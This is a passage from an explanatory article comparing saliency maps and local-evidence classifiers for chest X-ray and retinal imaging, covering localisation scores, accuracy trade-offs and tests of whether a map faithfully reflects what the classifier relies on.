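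| Support devices | 0.668 | 0.409 | 0.272 | 0.933 |
| Lung lesion | 0.564 | 0.281 | 0.216 | 0.850 |
| Oedema | 0.601 | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.769 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.308 | 0.718 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.269 | 0.464 | 0.376 | 0.972 |
| Average of ten findings | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.376 | 0.814 |

The raw map did best on thin or small targets, where Grad-CAM is weakest. For support devices, its hit rate was more than twice Grad-CAM's, and the test set has enough of them to make the difference clear. The raw map also did better on pneumothorax and lung lesions, but the test set has very few cases of either. For an enlarged heart, the raw map was worse than Grad-CAM. No single square contains both edges of the heart, so the classifier can't compare the heart's width with that of the chest and has to rely on what the heart and its borders look like up close.

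On a single pass, the two versions of the map must have their highest point in the same place, because multiplying a whole map by one number does not move its highest point. The difference probably arises when the software averages the maps of shifted X-rays, because each shifted X-ray has its own predicted probability. The smoothed map therefore combines many calculations and does not show the exact calculation behind the one prediction a doctor receives.

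Grad-CAM was also a fairly weak baseline in this comparison. MedicalPatchNet's average hit rate is 60% of the radiologists'. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 reached 65% of the radiologists' hit rate on CheXlocalize, although they pooled the findings instead of averaging over them. So MedicalPatchNet improves on Grad-CAM for its own type of network, but may not locate disease better than the best standard combination of network and explanation method.

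The overlap scores depend on which cases count.

| Average IoU | Evidence map, raw | Evidence map, scaled | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Including false alarms and missed findings | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.054 |
| Correctly detected findings only | 0.164 | 0.168 | 0.227 | 0.238 |

When false alarms and misses count, the scaled map scores best. Part of its advantage probably comes from the scaling, which dims the whole map when the classifier gives a finding a low probability. Developers could apply the same step to Grad-CAM. The raw map scores hardly better than Grad-CAM. But on correctly detected findings, both Grad-CAM methods overlap the radiologists' outlines considerably better, perhaps because their broad, smooth patches suit large outlines.

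Small findings remained hard to localise even for classifiers built to show local evidence. MedicalPatchNet's hit rate for pleural effusion was 0.788 when the radiologists' outline was larger than the median and 0.345 when it was smaller.

### Exact evidence for something other than the disease

A faithful evidence map can still mark healthy tissue or a piece of equipment if the classifier relies on it. In everyday photographs, Brendel and Bethge's BagNet often recognised the tench, a freshwater fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold up their catch for the camera.

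On an X-ray that MedicalPatchNet wrongly classified as showing a pneumothorax, its evidence map traced a chest drain more clearly than the three saliency methods did.

A map of local evidence can be informative even when there is no lesion to find and the evidence comes from normal anatomy. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) describes a BagNet that predicted a person's sex from a fundus photograph. The optic disc mostly provided evidence for "male" and the macula, the central part of the retina, for "female".

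Small patches also can't reveal every shortcut. If one hospital's X-ray machine gives all its images a slightly different contrast, every patch contains the same clue, and the map is evenly bright. The MedicalPatchNet paper acknowledges this limit and adds that the map shows which patch mattered but not what the network responded to inside it.

To examine the boxes on false positives more closely, Djoumessi and colleagues showed two clinicians 30 photographs labelled healthy that the sparse BagNet had classified as diseased with more than 75% confidence. The boxes typically contained real microaneurysms or exudates, which the clinicians considered too few or too mild for a diagnosis. Others contained unrelated abnormalities, such as clumps or inflammatory cells in the gel that fills the eye. For two of the photographs shown in the paper, the clinicians disagreed about whether the eye had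 retinopathy. These boxes would help a doctor quickly see why the network flagged a photograph and how weak the evidence is.

### The cost in accuracy

All these classifiers come close to standard networks, but each one missed more disease.

| Classifier | Task | Area under ROC curve, standard network | Area under ROC curve, local evidence | Sensitivity, standard network | Sensitivity, local evidence |
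|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse BagNet (2023) | Retinopathy of grade 2 or above | 0.960 | 0.937 | 0.810 | 0.750 |
| Sparse BagNet (2025) | Retinopathy of any grade | 0.935 | 0.904 | 0.765 | 0.709 |
| Proto-BagNet | Drusen on OCT | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.940 |
| MedicalPatchNet | 14 chest X-ray labels | 0.911 | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.763 |

Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 test scans with drusen, while the ResNet-50 missed two. For the two BagNets and MedicalPatchNet, specificity rose slightly as sensitivity fell, so a different cut-off would recover some of the missed cases. It would not recover all of them, because the area under the curve, which does not depend on the cut-off, also fell. On the ten outside collections, the sparse BagNet of 2025 had a smaller area under the curve than the ResNet-50 on six and a larger one on four.

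The loss is greatest for disease that extends beyond a patch. MedicalPatchNet's area under the ROC curve for pneumonia was 0.815 with 64-pixel patches and 0.906 with 256-pixel patches, but the larger patches each covered a quarter of the X-ray, so the map had only four cells. For macular degeneration, whose lesions are often larger than those of early retinopathy, the plain BagNet classified 74.5% of photographs correctly and a ResNet 78.2%. Adding attention raised the BagNet's accuracy to 76.8%, but its evidence was no longer strictly local.

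The sparse BagNet did worst on severe retinopathy (grade 3). When Djoumessi and colleagues trained it to assign one of five grades, it identified none of the severe cases correctly and graded 95% of them as moderate. They suggest that small patches can't capture the larger lesions of advanced disease. However, the BagNet without a sparsity penalty used patches of the same size and graded 52% of the severe cases correctly, so the penalty must be partly responsible. Only 3% of the photographs were grade 3, so learning to recognise them may have reduced the classification loss by less than the extra activity in the maps would have added to the penalty. A screening programme would still refer patients graded as moderate, but the grade would understate how urgently those with severe disease need treatment.

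## When a map misses the lesion, is the classifier or the map at fault?

A low overlap score doesn't show whether the classifier or the map is at fault. Saporta and colleagues illustrate this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* with two imaginary classifiers that always give the right answer. One relies on the disease, and the other relies on something that accompanies it, such as a chest drain. Either classifier's map can be faithful, meaning that it shows what the classifier relies on, or unfaithful.

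| Classifier relies on | Map | Where the map is bright | What needs fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | Faithful | On the disease | Nothing |
| The drain | Faithful | On the drain | The classifier |
| The disease | Unfaithful | Possibly elsewhere | The map method |
| The drain | Unfaithful | Possibly elsewhere | Both |

Three of the four combinations can give a low score, and one can't tell them apart by accuracy because both classifiers are always right. Saporta and colleagues worry most about a sound classifier with an unfaithful map, since a hospital might reject the classifier for a fault in the map. They conclude that nobody should use saliency maps to judge whether a classifier relies on the right region.

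Even the first combination can score badly. A faithful map leaves out lesions that the classifier doesn't use, and it loses points for highlighting lesions that the annotators missed.

A high score is just as ambiguous, because an unfaithful map can still highlight the lesion if disease usually occurs there or if the method brightens any conspicuous shape. Experiments on the classifier can help distinguish these cases.

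### Replacing the network's weights

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when someone erases that learning. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, credits this check to Adebayo and colleagues. Arun and colleagues applied it to their chest X-ray networks:

1. Compute a map with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the map again.
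3. Continue back towards the first layer until all the weights are random.
4. Compare the final map with the original by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and 0 for pictures with no structure in common.

A method passed if this similarity was lower than the average similarity between 50 random pairs of the trained network's maps. The team also checked whether the trained network's maps matched the experts' marks better than maps from a network with random weights did.

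| Method | Randomisation, pneumothorax | Randomisation, pneumonia | Trained network localises better, pneumothorax | Trained network localises better, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backprop | Pass | Pass | Yes | No difference |
| Plain gradient | Fail | Pass | Yes | Yes |
| XRAI | Fail | Fail | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Fail | Fail | Yes | No difference |
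| SmoothGrad and smoothed Integrated Gradients | Fail | Pass | No difference | No, worse |

For pneumonia, in the last row, these two methods matched the radiologists' boxes better on a network with random weights than on the trained one. The random network had learned nothing about pneumonia, so the overlap must have come from the X-rays or from the way the methods draw their maps.

Failing the randomisation test is evidence against the map, but passing it is much weaker evidence in the map's favour. Maps of pure noise would pass, because they don't resemble each other. The test is also easier to pass for methods whose maps look much the same for every patient, because the pass mark depends on the average similarity between pairs of maps.

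The results also depend on the images. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, ran a similar test on networks for bone and joint diagnosis, and XRAI and Integrated Gradients both passed.

Grad-CAM passed the randomization test on both networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained. When they replaced only the final classification layer with random weights, the new maps had an average rank correlation with the originals of 0.030 for the DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the vision transformer. A low correlation was almost guaranteed for the DenseNet-121, because Grad-CAM uses that layer's weights to combine the feature maps. Grad-CAM passed on the transformer even though it agreed so poorly with LIME and SHAP that the team preferred those two methods for that network.

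### Training the network again

Researchers can also train a second network and see whether it produces the same maps. Arun and colleagues compared two InceptionV3 networks that started from different random weights, and an InceptionV3 with a DenseNet-121. For pneumothorax, the similarity between the two InceptionV3 networks' maps ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI. Two U-Nets trained on the experts' outlines scored 0.976. Between the InceptionV3 and the DenseNet-121, XRAI was still the most consistent method, but its similarity fell to 0.487.

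XRAI's consistency is less reassuring because the method failed the randomisation test on both datasets. A method that ignored the network and traced the ribs would produce identical maps for any two networks. Consistent maps are therefore good evidence only if they also change when the network's weights are randomised.

Unstable maps aren't necessarily unfaithful either, because two accurate networks can rely on different signs. Ayhan and colleagues show some evidence of this on OCT. Their five InceptionV3 networks gave probabilities between 0.18 and 0.99 for one slice with active disease. In the examples they present, networks that agreed on the diagnosis usually had more similar maps than networks that disagreed. So some of the variation between maps probably reflects real differences between the networks, although the team chose these slices because they had caused disagreement.

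Radiologists don't agree perfectly either. In the study by Venkatesh and colleagues, their average IoU was 0.613. Maps from retrained networks of the same design overlapped with an IoU of 0.427 to 0.551, depending on the method, so the best method was nearly as consistent as the radiologists. For networks of different designs, the range was 0.250 to 0.502.

### Removing the regions that a map marks

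A more direct test is to remove what the map marks and measure how far the output falls. Ayhan and colleagues did this for both of their retinal diseases:

1. Divide the image into patches, 64 by 64 pixels for fundus photographs and 4 by 4 for OCT slices.
2. Add up the map's values in each patch and rank the patches.
3. Replace the top four patches with random noise and record the predicted probability of disease.
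4. Continue with the next four, and compare the fall with the one caused by removing patches in random order.

They then repeated the procedure with the ophthalmologists' outlines instead of a map, ranking patches by how many outlined pixels they contained. This shows whether the network also relies on the regions the experts consider important.

On fundus photographs, covering patches with noise in the experts' order lowered the output about as much as following the best map, from Guided Backprop. But the team compared the results after ten steps, when noise covered 40 of the 64 patches, or 63% of the photograph. Almost any sensible order would have covered many lesions by then. The team accept that the large patches and widespread lesions probably hid differences between the networks and the clinicians.

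The OCT test was much finer, with noise covering just under 6% of the slice after 200 steps. At first, the output fell by similar amounts whether the noise followed the experts' order or the maps' orders. It soon almost stopped falling with the experts' order but kept falling with the maps' orders. At 200 steps, the experts' order had a smaller effect than any of the 14 saliency methods.

The flattening is partly a result of the test's design, because once the outlined fluid is gone, all the remaining patches tie at zero and the experts' order becomes random. The further fall in the maps' curves is more informative because it means the networks also used something outside the outlines. Ayhan and colleagues suggest this was the fovea, where the maps were also bright. This is plausible, but the extra evidence could also have been fluid the ophthalmologist missed or tissue just outside the outline.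 Covering only the fovea would test their explanation directly.

#### Overlap and removal can rank methods differently

The table gives the ranks of four methods among the 14, with 1 the best. Neighbouring ranks often did not differ significantly.

| Method | Fundus, overlap | Fundus, removal | OCT, overlap | OCT, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 2 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
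| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Deconvnet | 14 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Integrated Gradients overlapped poorly with the fluid on OCT, but removing the regions it marked lowered the output more than removing the regions marked by any other method. Its low overlap is therefore probably at least partly because the networks used areas outside the fluid. SmoothGrad overlapped well with the lesions on fundus photographs, but removing the regions it marked had the smallest effect on the output.

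The two tests together can sometimes show that the map is at fault. If the regions a method marks match neither the lesions nor the evidence the network uses, the method is probably at fault. On EfficientNet, for example, the LRP variants came last in both overlap and removal, although the classifier was about as accurate as the older networks.

Wollek and colleagues also removed patches starting with those the map marked as least important. If the map is faithful, the output should barely change at first. An early fall means the map has left out something the network uses. Removing the brightest patches first can fail to reveal this omission.

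### Does the output fall for the wrong reason?

The main objection to removal tests is that they create unnatural images. A retina with squares of random noise is unlike anything in the training set, so the output may fall because the network reacts to the noise itself, even if the squares covered nothing important. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, researchers have shown that filling removed areas with a fixed value can distort the results. Patch size and the choice of filling also affect the results.

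Comparing a map's ranking with a random order, as Ayhan and colleagues did, helps only partly. A fundus photograph is a disc with black corners, and noise on the retina may disturb a network more than noise in a corner. A map could therefore beat the random order by ranking the retina above the corners, even if it found no lesions.

*CheXthought* shows how much the filling can matter on chest X-rays. Researchers blacked out the region that defines each finding and counted how often a model still reported it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a general vision-language model, still reported 19.6% of findings overall, including 75% of pleural effusions and 41.6% of pneumothoraces, but no enlarged hearts. This could mean that the model often relies on something other than the effusion or the trapped air, but air is dark on an X-ray, so a black rectangle may itself look like a pneumothorax. Blacking out the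 heart also removes what the model needs to judge its size, which would explain why it reported no enlarged hearts.

One reply to the objection is to retrain the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* describes how Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of the images and trained new networks on what remained. Such gaps shouldn't be unusual inputs for a network trained on them. Several saliency methods did little better than random rankings on this test. However, the map was meant to explain the original network, not the new one. If the original relied on 10 of 30 microaneurysms, a new network could learn to use the other 20 and be just as accurate, even though the map had correctly marked the first 10.

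Another reply is to fill the gap with something realistic, as a method called ROAD does, so that the image still resembles the training data. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* goes further by using edited X-rays to show whether the model's answer depends on the region the expert marked, before anyone scores a map.

This approach comes closest to solving Saporta's problem, since a map that misses a region the classifier's answer depends on must be at fault. The conclusion holds only if the edit leaves the rest of the X-ray unchanged, because other changes could also alter the answer. The approach is also limited to chest X-rays for now, since no other type of medical image has both public expert marks and a public model that can edit a chosen region.

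### Comparing a map with the effect of covering each region

Removal tests depend mostly on the order of the brightest patches. Qiu's covering test instead uses every region of a 16 by 16 grid and calculates the rank correlation between the map and the changes in the class score. The table compares these correlations with overlap on ChestX-ray14 for the two standard maps and PACE, Qiu's combined map.

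| Measure | Class activation map | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of boxes with IoU above 0.1 | 0.527 | 0.569 | 0.636 |
| Share of boxes with IoU above 0.5 | 0.141 | 0.123 | 0.097 |
| Correlation with covering, DenseNet-121 | 0.223 | 0.205 | 0.154 |
| Correlation with covering, ResNet-50 | 0.160 | 0.142 | 0.105 |
| Correlation with covering, ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.192 | 0.177 | 0.145 |

PACE had the best overlap at the loose cut-off and the lowest correlation on all three networks. The order was the same on CheXlocalize, with correlations of 0.238, 0.197 and 0.139. Qiu therefore recommends the class activation map for understanding why the classifier made a prediction, and PACE for finding a rough location.

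All the correlations are low, even for the class activation map, whose values average exactly to the score, apart from the bias. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that a map is wrong. Covering one cell of the image can affect several cells of the network's coarse grid, and many regions probably have so little effect that their ranks are mostly noise. The correlation is more useful for comparing maps of the same classifier than as an absolute measure of faithfulness.

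Even the comparison between map methods can depend on the test. Qiu also measured the area under the deletion curve, which tracks the classifier's output as image regions are removed in the order given by the map. On this measure, PACE came last on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 but beat Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) ran the same test on the attention maps of newer medical vision-language models. Qiu reports that six of the seven correlations were negative, between −0.050 and −0.168, so covering brighter regions tended to affect the output slightly less than covering dimmer ones. Grad-CAM maps for two ordinary chest X-ray classifiers had correlations of 0.170 and 0.209, close to Qiu's own results for the same network designs.

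*Attention Without Grounding* calls a map faithful only if it passes both this test and a comparison with expert boxes. Under that definition, a map that correctly showed a classifier's reliance on a chest drain could count as unfaithful. Reporting the two results separately is more useful, because readers can then tell whether to suspect the classifier or the map.

### Changing the prediction without changing the map

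Zhang, Chao and colleagues ran two experiments in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (2024), which followed their earlier paper *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* (2022). They searched for tiny changes to an image that would change either the prediction or the map without changing the other.

They summarised each experiment by the prediction–saliency correlation. The short method description *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2023) defines it as the correlation between how much the prediction changes and how much the map changes. A value near 1 means the two change together, and a value near 0 means they change independently.

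On CheXpert, the best of seven saliency methods scored only 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the second. For cardiomegaly on a DenseNet-121, altering the X-rays in the first experiment reduced the area under the ROC curve from 0.84 to 0.07, so the network almost always rated healthy hearts as more likely to be enlarged than enlarged ones. But the Grad-CAM maps still had a structural similarity of 0.82 to the original maps. In the second experiment, which tested the reverse, the area under the curve stayed at about 0.85 while the similarity fell to 0.38.

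Two radiologists tried to identify the altered images in 270 pairs and were right less than 44.8% of the time. The team also tested a commercial prototype without access to its internal workings. They reduced its area under the ROC curve by 8.6% without affecting its maps.

For gradient maps, some of this follows from the linear approximation behind them. A small change δ to the image changes the score by about Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. The gradient itself changes by about

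gᵢ(x + δ) − gᵢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the gradient at pixel i changes with the brightness of pixel j. If the network is nearly linear around the image, H is close to zero, so the score can change a great deal while the map hardly changes.

In a linear classifier with 100,000 input pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.005 against the sign of its weight lowers the score by 5. If the score was 2.5, the probability falls from 0.92 to 0.08. The gradient map stays the same and still gives the correct weight for every pixel. A gradient map with a low prediction–saliency correlation may therefore still be faithful, because it may correctly show the classifier's sensitivity. But a doctor can't take an unchanged map as evidence that the prediction is still sound.

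These changes are also deliberate attacks, which ordinary differences between scans are unlikely to reproduce. The results matter most if someone might tamper with images, and are weaker evidence of how often maps mislead in normal use.

### What maps reveal about chest drains and other shortcuts

Chest drains are a well-documented shortcut, and they show how hard it can be to tell whether the classifier or the map is at fault. The pneumothorax images that Arun and colleagues used came from ChestX-ray14, where drains are so common that their networks may well have learned to detect the drains.

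Arun and colleagues point out that much of a chest drain can lie outside the outlined pneumothorax, so a faithful map of a classifier that relied on drains would score badly. In their study, Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test but did no better for pneumothorax than an average of the experts' marks. The classifier could be at fault for relying on drains, but Grad-CAM's coarse grid would also score badly on such a thin target. The team did not measure how much of the maps fell on drains, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Removing only the drain from each X-ray, and then only the trapped air, would show which one the classifier relies on.

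A map can reveal a drain because a drain has a definite position, and some of the maps that Wollek and colleagues examined did so. Other shortcuts are harder to recognise. Arun and colleagues mention that small lung volumes and the use of a portable X-ray machine suggest that a patient is in hospital, which may make pneumonia more likely. If a classifier responded to small lungs, its map could be bright over the lungs, much like the map of a classifier that had found pneumonia.

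Some classifier failures have nothing to do with which region the model uses. Chapagai and colleagues' DenseNet-121 had a sensitivity for oedema of 0.424 on NIH patients but only 0.008 on Stanford patients. Its area under the ROC curve for oedema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it could rank patients there fairly well. The main problem was the cut-off, which the team had chosen on NIH patients. Almost no Stanford patients with oedema had scores that reached it. A class activation map doesn't include the cut-off, so even a faithful map that highlighted the oedema would not have revealed the problem.
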